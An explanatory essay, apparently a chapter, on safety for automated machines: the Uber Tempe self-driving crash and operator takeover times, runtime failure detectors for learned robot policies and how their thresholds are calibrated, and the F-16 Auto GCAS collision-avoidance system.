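Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but got no signal that the delay had begun.

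If the danger was still there afterwards, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only when this would prevent the collision. If hard braking would only make the impact less severe, the car sounded the alert and slowed gently.

The purpose was to avoid false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag may be hit from behind, and Uber had some reason to worry about this. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of them. It accepts that a short delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but criticises combining this with a rule against braking just to soften an impact.

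The steam plant described earlier also waits before shutting down, but it has time to spare. In Tempe, the delay used up most of the time left before impact. Braking lightly while checking for a false alarm would have been a better compromise, since a car can release its brakes if there is no danger.

Uber later removed the delay, allowed emergency braking to soften an impact, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, setting it at 20 metres per second cubed. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Uber was by then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where a car needs about a third of the braking distance.

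### Whether the car could have stopped

Police tests at the site showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9.0 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is the distance travelled during the driver's reaction time $t_r$ plus the braking distance:

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The car was travelling at 44.3 mph (19.8 metres per second) when it first detected the pedestrian. If an attentive driver had taken 1.5 seconds to react, the car would have travelled 29.7 metres before braking and another 21.7 metres while braking. That total of about 51 metres is less than half of the 107 metres available.

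The NTSB is more cautious, because the car was still leaving a bend at that point and a driver might reasonably have been looking elsewhere. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet (74 metres) away. From there, the same driver would still have stopped with about 22 metres to spare. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond.

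The calculation is much tighter if nobody reacts until the software recognises the emergency. Adding up the recorded speeds over the last 1.2 seconds gives a remaining distance of about 22.3 metres. The impact speed after braking over a distance $d$ is

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad}$$

At a $v_0$ of 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second), full braking stops the car in 20.7 metres. The table compares this with slower ways of braking from the same moment.

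| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits at the time) | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 0.92 g after a delay of 0.2 seconds | 14 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | Stops 1.6 metres short |

Removing the one-second delay would have changed little by itself, because under Uber's limits the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, longer than the time left before impact. But the delay also ruled out a better outcome, because even full braking 0.2 seconds before impact would only have reduced the impact speed to about 36 mph.

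These figures assume the woman's position stays the same, but a slower car would also have given her more time to get out of its way. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of how she might have walked. The car braked 1.4 seconds before impact, missed her in 17 variations, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. However, the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, in which the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

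Uber had switched Volvo's system off because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo which braking commands took priority, and it left the Volvo system on.

### Why the operator missed her

The operator was watching a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Over the whole trip, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

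The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction, and that Uber's poor oversight of its operators contributed. The agency described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch an automated system less carefully than it needs. Research in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants has found this complacency, and people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails. The operator therefore becomes a less reliable safeguard as the software improves. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the software driving.

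The operator's attention didn't slowly drift during the drive, because the television show she was watching started about three minutes before the car reached the public road. That looks more like misconduct, but Uber had also caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it rarely checked the videos. With that many violations, the job itself was probably part of the problem.

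Supervising a car is also harder than driving it, even for someone who follows all the rules. A driver who sees a pedestrian brakes, but a supervisor first has to work out whether the car will brake by itself. Suppose the car normally brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. At 44.3 mph, it would have to start about 3.3 seconds before reaching the pedestrian, and until then the supervisor has no reason to think anything is wrong. Full braking must begin no later than about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop the car in time. This leaves the supervisor about 2.2 seconds to notice that the car is not slowing down, realise that it won't, and press the pedal.

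### How long people take to regain control

Takeover time is the time from an alert until the driver resumes control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that the term has two meanings. In some studies, takeover time ends when the driver touches the controls. In others, it ends at the first deliberate input, usually a noticeable turn of the wheel or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The time to touch the controls hardly varies between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex, so it is a poor measure of whether the driver has understood what is happening.

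Liang and colleagues use deliberate input as their definition. They report two sets of averages:

- In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.
- In a 2019 meta-analysis, the average was 2.72 seconds, and averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. SWOV's *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* describes this work, which drew on 129 studies.

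The Tempe operator's reaction time was close to these averages when she had enough warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The final alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

As with a monitor, the average response time doesn't show how slow the slowest responses are. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that the review cites, young drivers in dense traffic needed 3.52 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses and are often modeled as log-normal. If the times in this experiment followed that distribution, one driver in twenty would need more than 5.7 seconds. Some of the variation comes from lasting differences between people. *Highly automated driving*, a study of individual abilities, found that working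 memory was the main factor in whether drivers took over successfully.

The evidence on what makes people take over faster is less consistent. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, Sekadakis and Yannis pooled 51 studies and found that alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times. They also found shorter times in heavier traffic, whereas Körber's young drivers took almost a second longer in dense traffic than in light. The pooled studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of traffic.

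Sekadakis and Yannis found that faster takeovers went with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This may be partly because people react fastest in the most dangerous situations. Control also takes time to settle after the driver's first input. In two simulator experiments, *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) found that drivers needed eight to ten seconds before their speed and steering stabilised. This delay matters more for steering around someone than for an emergency stop, which requires only a foot on the brake.

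### A worker with an emergency-stop button

Uber's cars had a red knob on the console that switched the software off when the operator pushed it down. It resembled the emergency-stop button on a factory robot, except that it gave the operator control instead of stopping the car. Pressing a robot's button is easier than taking over a car, so the time drivers need to take over is only a rough guide to how quickly a worker would react. But the worker still has to notice the danger, understand it and reach the button.

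In the earlier example of a robot arm and a person approaching each other, the time to harm was 385 milliseconds. Braking took 250 milliseconds and sending the command took 20. That would leave a colleague with a stop button 115 milliseconds to notice the danger, understand it and press the button, which no one can do.

The button helps little even in an easier case. Suppose the arm is moving at one metre per second towards someone who is standing still, and a colleague presses the button after one second. The arm covers about 1.1 metres before it stops, which is more than the reach of the one-metre arm used earlier. If the colleague took 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time, the arm would cover 2.9 metres. The colleague is probably also watching their own work. If the person in danger holds the button instead, they may pull away before they think of pressing it.

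The button is still worth having because it can free someone the arm has clamped or stop a robot that keeps repeating a dangerous movement. But it can't replace a sensor that stops the arm before the first contact.

### The case for keeping a person

Defenders of human supervision can point out that the operator in Tempe failed because she wasn't watching, and that an attentive one would probably have prevented the death. Uber's operators routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, which the software wasn't designed to account for, yet none of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents involved hitting a pedestrian. Attentive operators may be part of the reason, although the NTSB doesn't report how often they intervened.

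People can also recognise problems that nobody anticipated. In one of the earlier incidents, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane and the operator swerved to avoid it, though the test car then hit a parked car. A worker beside a robot might smell burning or see that the gripper has begun to drop parts. These problems with the robot develop over minutes, so it hardly matters if the worker takes five seconds to respond.

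Several remedies could make a human supervisor more reliable, and Uber adopted some of them after the crash. The crash record shows roughly how much each would have helped.

Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. This probably reduces tiredness, but the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue in the Tempe operator, who had been driving for only about 45 minutes.

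**Attention monitoring.** A new camera sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor. If the chime had come after three seconds, the operator would have looked up about three seconds before impact. That would have left her 1.9 seconds to see the woman and brake fully, less than the average takeover time. The report may be more useful, since few people would watch television if they knew their supervisor would see the video. But the camera can't detect when an operator is looking at the road without paying attention.

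Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and went back to two afterwards. A colleague in the next seat would have made it awkward to watch a show, and might have seen the woman and shouted. But the second operator also records events on a tablet, which can take their eyes off the road, and both operators can come to trust a system that rarely fails.

The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommend warning drivers 5 to 15 seconds ahead. On average, this gives drivers 2.65 seconds to take over and another 6 to deal with the situation, about 8.7 seconds in total. The car in Tempe first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so it could not have warned the operator 8.7 seconds ahead. A warning at first detection might still have been enough, because if the operator had again taken three seconds, she would have had about 47 metres left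 and needed 22 to stop. But to warn her that early, the software would have had to alert her to every unidentified object near the road. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake very early takeover requests for false alarms and ignore them.

Even well-timed warnings only work for dangers that the machine recognises, and in many of those cases the machine could brake by itself. The person is there mainly to catch the dangers that the machine misses and so gives no warning about.

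## Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Researchers have been trying to automate part of the human supervisor's job with failure detectors, runtime monitors that signal when a learned policy is unlikely to complete its task.

One way to build a failure detector is to train a program on recordings of many failures. But staging failures can damage the robot and its surroundings, and there are too many kinds to collect. A gripper may miss a cup, drop it, crush it or put it in the wrong cupboard. Many detectors therefore learn only from successful runs and signal when a new run looks different. They can catch faults that nobody anticipated, but they can also react to harmless changes.

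### Comparing one plan with the next

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, describe Sentinel, a detector they first presented in 2024. It looks for two kinds of failure. In an erratic failure, the robot's planned movements keep changing. In a task progression failure, the movements are steady but don't accomplish the task, as when an arm keeps pulling at a locked drawer.

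Sentinel detects erratic failures by checking whether a policy's successive plans agree where they overlap. Many policies plan in chunks. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight, takes a new picture and plans another 16. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If the run is going well, the two should roughly agree. If the old plan moves the gripper towards the cup and the new one moves it away, something may be wrong.

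But two good plans can also differ, because a policy may pass a vase on the left in one plan and on the right in the next. Sentinel therefore compares the whole range of plans the policy might produce at each point. If $p_j^{\text{old}}$ and $p_j^{\text{new}}$ are the distributions of the overlapping movements before and after the $j$-th replanning, and $D$ measures how far apart they are, the score after $k$ replannings is

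$$\eta_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} D\left(p_j^{\text{old}},\, p_j^{\text{new}}\right)$$

This check can't detect task progression failures, because a robot that keeps pulling at a locked drawer has consistent plans. Sentinel detects these with a vision-language model, which judges from camera images of the run whether the robot is making progress. The model takes several seconds to respond, so Agia and colleagues use it only for less urgent failures.

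Sentinel was tested on simulated tasks such as closing a box and covering an object, and on real-robot tasks such as pushing a chair up to a table. Sentinel's two checks together detected 18% more failures than either did alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) stresses that the method needs neither recorded failures nor task-specific training.

The consistency check works less well on some other tasks. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), the check reached a balanced accuracy of 0.88 for the chair but only 0.48 for sorting blocks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that a detector flags and the share of successful runs that it doesn't flag, so random guessing would score 0.5. The blocks are probably harder because the robot can start with either one. When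 the policy settles on a block, its plans change sharply even though nothing is wrong.

A faster program can also judge progress. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, read it from the policy's own internal activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to a movement. They fitted a simple linear formula that estimates from these numbers how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The detector compares this estimate $\hat{\zeta}_t$ with the share that should remain after time $t$ if successful runs last $\mu_T$ on average:

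$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

If a task normally takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10 seconds. If the formula estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3 and the robot is well behind schedule.

Across six simulated and six real tasks with the VLA model π0.5, this detector had an AUROC of about 0.78, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success about 78% of the time. Chance would again give 0.5. The detector runs between 5 and 20,000 times faster than a monitor that uses a separate large model.

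### Setting the threshold

A detector produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score may go before the robot stops. Conformal calibration is a method for choosing this threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate $\alpha$. Engineers record $n$ successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value at position

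$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 successful runs and a target of 5%, $51 \times 0.95$ is 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score, or the second highest.

This works because a new successful run is equally likely to land at any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top two, a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. A robot that does 1,000 tasks a day could therefore stop unnecessarily about 39 times a day, which is within the 50 allowed by the 5% target.

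A stricter limit on false stops requires more data. To guarantee at most one false stop in 1,000 tasks, engineers need at least 999 successful runs. With ten runs, the lowest rate they can guarantee is one in 11, about 9%.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of runs that engineers might have recorded. A factory calibrates with only one set, which may contain unusually low scores. With 50 runs and a 5% target, the threshold has a 28% chance of producing more than 5% false alarms in the long run.

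The guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures, so a detector that never signals would satisfy it perfectly.

Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, so many detectors use a threshold that changes with time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets it at $\mu_t + b_t$, the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin. The margin is chosen so that an entire successful run stays below the threshold with a specified probability. Allowing 5% of successful runs to exceed the threshold at each moment separately is simpler, but false alarms then become more likely over the whole run. If a run had 20 independent moments, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

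### Why unfamiliar conditions break the guarantee

Conformal calibration assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. If someone shuffled the 51 runs, nobody could tell from the scores which one was new. The assumption is plausible if the robot, room, lighting and tasks all stay the same.

Suppose the robot then moves to a kitchen with a dark worktop. Every picture now differs from the calibration pictures, so every score is a little higher and every run exceeds the threshold. Even if the robot still does its work perfectly, the false-alarm rate is 100% instead of 5%. The guarantee doesn't apply until the engineers record another 50 successful runs in the new kitchen.

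Mahato and Ren (2026) caution in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* that even without a sudden change, the guarantee may not hold if runs are dependent over time. For example, if a camera lens slowly gets dirty, today's runs resemble yesterday's more than those from the month of calibration.

Failure detectors can get much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained several detectors on three tasks and tested them on three others. The AUROC of FAIL-Detect, which measures how unusual the policy's internal activations are, fell from 0.90 to 0.63. SAFE, which is trained on labelled successes and failures, fell only from 0.93 to 0.90. Almost everything in a new task is unusual, so novelty alone is a poor predictor of failure.

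### Requiring two warning signs

Römer and colleagues try to reduce such false alarms with FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only if the pictures look unfamiliar and the policy's plans are also scattered.

One kind of failure detector uses two neural networks to measure how unfamiliar an input is. The first has random, fixed settings and turns each input into arbitrary numbers. The second is trained to reproduce those numbers, but only for inputs from successful runs. Its outputs therefore match the first network's on familiar inputs and differ on new ones.

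To measure scatter, FIPER samples many plans from the same picture and sorts the planned positions into bins. If a share $q_b$ of the plans falls into bin $b$, the entropy is

$$E = -\sum_b q_b \log q_b$$

If half the plans go left around a vase and half go right, they fall into only two bins and the entropy is 0.69, compared with 2.30 if they spread evenly over ten bins. A policy with two good options therefore gets a low score. FIPER adds up both scores over a short window, so a single odd image has little effect.

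Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They calibrated it with 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The table shows average results for different settings.

| Signs required | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successful runs flagged | Alarm time, as share of maximum run length |
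|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Set separately for each moment | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Both | Band calibrated for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either | Set separately for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The setting that flags 92% of failures would also interrupt about one successful run in three, and the guarantee doesn't cover its threshold. It does cover the band and the constant threshold when both signs are required, but these flagged 16% and 13% of successful runs, while the target rates averaged 5.5%. This is probably because some test runs used different block sizes, target positions and starting rope arrangements, so they were no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs.

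### Watching the objects

Another approach is to check whether the objects are moving as they should. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, use a program that outlines the objects involved in the task and places a grid of points on each one. Their detector estimates how likely the movement of these points, $x$, is during a normal run, given the robot's own position and the task, which together make up $c$. It uses a normalizing flow, a learned transformation $f_c$ that turns the complicated pattern of normal movements into a simple bell curve. The anomaly score is

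$$-\log p(x \mid c) = -\log p_Z\big(f_c(x)\big) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term measures how far the transformed movement is from the centre of the bell curve, and the second corrects for the stretching that the transformation causes. The score is low when the cup rises with the gripper and high when the gripper rises but the cup stays on the table.

The detector was trained on 50 successful demonstrations of each of ten simulated household tasks, then tested on three faults: the gripper failed to close, the object slipped, or the arm put a book in the wrong compartment. For the open gripper, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.93, barely better than the 0.91 of GPT-5, a general-purpose model. But GPT-5 scored only 0.49 on the wrong compartment, no better than chance, though newer models may do better.

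On a real robot running the VLA model π0, the detector signalled within 100 milliseconds. When an experimenter took a ball from the gripper and put it on the table, the arm returned to its starting position and the policy tried again. AUROC doesn't depend on any particular threshold, so it doesn't measure how often the detector would interrupt a successful run.

### Detecting a frozen camera

A policy can also fail because it acts on out-of-date information about its surroundings. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the camera images, the measured joint positions and the planned movements are consistent. It uses the joint positions to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image. If the joints are moving but the image stays the same, the camera has probably frozen.

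The researchers tested ActFovea with π0 on 40 simulated tasks, with 2,000 runs for each disturbance. When a checked pattern covered part of the image, π0 alone succeeded in 49.3% of runs, and ActFovea raised this to 90.3%, mainly by reconstructing the hidden part. When images arrived three frames late, ActFovea raised success from 76.2% to 86.0%. A simpler rule that stopped the robot whenever its images were late reduced success to zero in this test, because every image was late.

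When the picture froze permanently, ActFovea stopped the robot in all 2,000 runs, on average two movements after detecting the fault. With the stopping function switched off, the robot made another 259 movements. These counts don't include the time needed to detect the fault.

Yu and colleagues report neither a false-alarm rate nor a computing time. Without any disturbance, the policy succeeded 93.8% of the time with ActFovea and 93.0% without it, so false alarms evidently ruined few tasks, though they may still have slowed the robot down. The stop can begin with a small backward movement, and Yu and colleagues do not claim that it avoids collisions.

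### Judging a movement before the robot makes it

The detectors so far mostly react to something that has already begun to go wrong. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is also meant to predict the result of a planned movement. One part estimates from the current image how likely the run is to fail. Another predicts how this estimate will change once the robot has made the planned movements. Either part can trigger an alarm, the second when the predicted risk is too high.

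ReAP learns from both successes and failures. Nobody has to mark the moment when a failure began. Every picture from a successful run gets a risk of zero, and in a failed run of $T$ pictures the risk rises evenly:

$$y_t = \frac{t}{T-1}$$

This is a crude assumption, since a robot that drops a plate halfway through was probably doing fine until then.

In four simulated combinations of policy and tasks, ReAP averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.80, which could mean that it flags 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of successful runs. On a real robot, it scored 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, with only 40 test runs per task. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms without letting them influence the robot, so the test doesn't show whether an alarm would have prevented any failures.

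The predictor seems to use the planned movements. Replacing them with movements from another run of the same task lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.67. But it predicts only one to ten movements ahead. For an arm that makes 50 movements a second, ten movements take 200 milliseconds, less than the 250 milliseconds that the arm in the earlier example needed to brake.

### How early the alarm comes

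The useful measure for preventing an injury is warning time, the time between the alarm and the harm. Most of these studies instead report how much of the run had passed when the alarm came. On average, FIPER's alarm came 30% of the way through the run, and ReAP's came 40.5% of the way through in simulation. The two figures aren't comparable, because ReAP's average counts a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run, while FIPER's leaves missed failures out.

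An alarm can also come early in the run and still be too late. Suppose a failed run lasts 20 seconds and the alarm comes after six, or 30% of the way through. If the robot dropped a pan of hot water after five seconds, the alarm came a second too late, even though 14 seconds of the run remained.

Measuring warning time requires knowing when the failure began. Park and colleagues train their detector to find this moment without anyone marking it. They treat the sharpest rise in the failure score as the start of the failure, and train the detector to give higher scores after it than before. They report that the alarms come close to the starts that people marked for comparison. This training makes the detector respond faster, but an alarm at the start of a failure leaves only as much time to intervene as the failure takes to cause harm.

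Computing time uses up part of this. Liu and colleagues measured several detectors on the same graphics card, with π0.5 as the policy.

| Program | Average time per check | Includes running the policy |
|---|---|---|
| ReAP, current picture only | 9.7 ms | No |
| Policy without a detector | 67.1 ms | Yes |
| ReAP, predicted result | 81.2 ms | Yes |
| Sentinel's consistency check | 223.9 ms | Yes |
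| FIPER | 224.7 ms | Yes |

Sentinel's consistency check and FIPER are slow here because the policy has to produce 32 plans instead of one. Agia and colleagues call the overhead of their check negligible, and Bhardwaj and colleagues measured it at 0.4 milliseconds, presumably excluding the time to produce the plans. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) points out that slowing the policy down can disturb the robot's movements and lead it into unfamiliar situations.

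In the earlier example of an arm and a person approaching each other, a detector has 82 of the 385 milliseconds left after the camera, the command and the brakes take theirs. ReAP's check of the current picture fits easily within that time, but the object-watching detector, with its limit of 100 milliseconds, might not. These figures are averages or typical values, and a safety calculation needs the longest possible delays.

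Computing time is often the smaller part of the delay, though. A detector that compares plans can run only when the policy makes a new one. If the policy plans half a second of movement at a time, up to half a second can pass before the next comparison. Adding up scores over several plans takes even longer. Römer and colleagues found that adding them up over the entire run, as Sentinel does, delays alarms much more, and that this method recognises failed runs mainly because they last longer than successful ones.

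### Too many warnings in use

Mahato and Ren show that a detector can look excellent in an analysis and still be a nuisance in operation. They studied OpenVLA, an open VLA model, on five simulated tasks. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a simple formula on the model's internal activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

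Within the failed runs, the formula distinguished these steps from the others with an AUROC of 0.972. But in runs with a normal picture, it averaged 3.32 separate warnings per run, which would mean more than 3,000 interruptions a day at 1,000 tasks a day.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.972 can still give so many warnings because dangerous steps are rare. If 1% of steps precede a failure, and a detector flags 90% of those steps and 5% of the others, about 85% of its warnings will be false.

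The threshold also contributed, because Mahato and Ren set it so that 5% of individual steps in normal runs would exceed it, which is much looser than allowing 5% of whole runs to do so. Calibrating on the highest score in each run would produce fewer warnings but miss more failures. Some of the warnings may have been correct, because the model failed in 43 of 100 runs even with a normal picture.

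The AUROC is probably too high, because the formula's training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. It fell to 0.689 when the researchers shifted the picture instead of covering part of it.

### Failed tasks and injured people

All these detectors predict whether a robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt someone. The robots in the tests sort blocks, fold cloth, stack plates and push chairs, and none of these tasks requires a person within the arm's reach. Runs are scored only on task completion, so a run would count as a success even if the arm hit someone before putting a cube in the right place.

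Unfamiliar conditions and danger can also occur separately. When Mahato and Ren changed the colours in the camera picture, the model completed all 100 runs, which was, oddly, better than its result with normal colours. A detector that stopped the robot because the colours looked strange would have correctly detected unfamiliar conditions but stopped the robot unnecessarily.

Danger is harder to detect when it was also present in the training demonstrations. Suppose a kitchen robot was trained on demonstrations in which its arm carried knives five centimetres from a colleague's hand at the worktop. The robot now carries knives just as close to its owner's hand. The images look familiar, the plans agree with each other and the knives reach the drawer on time, so nothing these detectors measure looks abnormal. Calibration makes this worse, because runs with such near misses count as successful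 and help set the threshold.

The task itself can also be harmful. When Grover had GPT-6 Astra put a knife into a toy basket, a progress monitor would have registered success once the knife was inside.

Some of the signals also don't suit a robot that works beside people. The detector by Zhou and colleagues takes in the positions of the robot and the objects involved in the task, so its inputs don't change if a child reaches in front of the arm without touching the robot or those objects. The progress formula raises a robot's score when it falls behind schedule, even if it is safely waiting for someone to walk past.

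Failure detectors can still prevent some injuries. A robot arm whose camera has frozen can't respond to anyone who comes near it, a robot whose plans keep changing is hard for people to avoid, and a dropped pan can burn someone's feet. A laser scanner detects none of these faults. But we don't know how many injuries the detectors would prevent, because the tests count failed tasks rather than injuries.

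A better test would put a mannequin beside the robot, as NIST researchers did for their separation formula, and record the smallest distance and any contact force in every run. A run with a near miss would then count as dangerous even if the robot stacked the plates correctly. Engineers could calibrate the threshold on runs that were both safe and successful, and measure how long before contact the warning came.

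Until such results exist, a failure detector is best limited like the learned person detector discussed earlier, so that it can slow the arm or hand over to a second controller but never override a safety-rated scanner. FIPER's most sensitive setting that requires both signs would unnecessarily slow about a third of successful runs.

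## Automatic ground collision avoidance: taking control at the last safe moment

An alarm from a failure detector helps only if the machine can still do something about the danger. The detectors described above measure how unusual a run looks or how far it has fallen behind schedule, but not how much time and space the fallback still has to work. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter jets measures this directly. It takes control from the pilot only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and has almost no time left to pull up.

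Auto GCAS reverses the arrangement in Tempe by making the machine the last safeguard for the person. A fighter pilot may faint in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA. The company's page *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics in which 75% of F-16 pilot deaths came from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

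*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for an Air Force magazine, describes a student pilot who fainted during a turn at more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity). His jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet (1,340 metres) in seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, could only shout "recover" over the radio. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet automatically rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

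### Predicting the escape

A simple warning system could extend the aircraft's current path and sound an alarm if it meets the ground. But a fast jet in a steep dive needs far more height to pull out than a slow one in a shallow descent, so the time to impact alone doesn't show whether an escape is still possible. Auto GCAS therefore keeps predicting the path of the escape itself, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. In simplified form, it takes over when

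$$\min_{t}\left[z_{\text{escape}}(t) - z_{\text{ground}}(t)\right] \le b$$

Here $z_{\text{escape}}(t)$ is the height the aircraft would have $t$ seconds into an escape started now, $z_{\text{ground}}(t)$ is the height of the terrain below that point, and $b$ is a buffer for errors in the map, the position and the prediction. As long as the smallest gap between the two heights is larger than $b$, the system can wait.

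The height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive depends on its speed $v$, the dive angle $\gamma$ and the load $n$ in multiples of $g$. If the speed stays constant, the loss is

$$\Delta z = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n - \cos\gamma}{n - 1}$$

A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 450 metres of altitude if it pulls out at 5 g, and about 1,640 metres at 2 g. If it kept diving, it would descend those distances in 2.5 and 9.3 seconds. These figures leave out the time needed to roll upright and build up the load, but they show why a strong manoeuvre allows a late intervention. A system limited to 2 g would have to interrupt many dives that the pilot was about to end anyway.

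Shapiro reports that the system first prompts the pilot to act and takes over only if the pilot does not respond. The system returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path, and the pilot can override it at any time. It keeps running its prediction after returning control, so it can trigger another escape if the pilot is still unconscious and the jet starts to descend again.

### Preventing collisions is the third priority

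The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's whole purpose, because most flights never come close to a collision, and on those flights the system can only make things worse. An unnecessary 5 g climb could injure the pilot or cause a crash with another jet flying in close formation.

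"Do no harm" means the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. "Do not interfere" means pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in formation without triggering it. Both requirements are reasons to intervene later, while the third sets the latest moment when intervening can still work.

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) applies the same priorities to small civilian aircraft. The study, sponsored by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, separates two kinds of needless activation. An activation is a nuisance if the aircraft merely climbs too early and the pilot doesn't have to do anything to stay safe. One that could lead to an accident unless the pilot steps in is classed as an unsafe condition, which needs much stricter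 limits. The study also notes that pilots often ignore or switch off ground warning systems that give too many false alarms, much as factory workers bypass safeguards that slow them down.

### How many pilots it has saved

According to the latest figures, from Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. They appear in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report on Israel's plan to install the system. Lockheed Martin's own page gives the same numbers, counted from late 2014.

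The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, probably because the page is older. Neither count includes other types of jet. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, but it is a weaker source.

Each save also involves a judgement about what the pilot would have done otherwise. The instructor in Shapiro's account could tell only from a recording of the cockpit display whether the student had woken up and recovered by himself. Lockheed Martin describes what appears to be the same flight and adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder. It is hard to believe he would have survived without the system, but other cases may be less clear.

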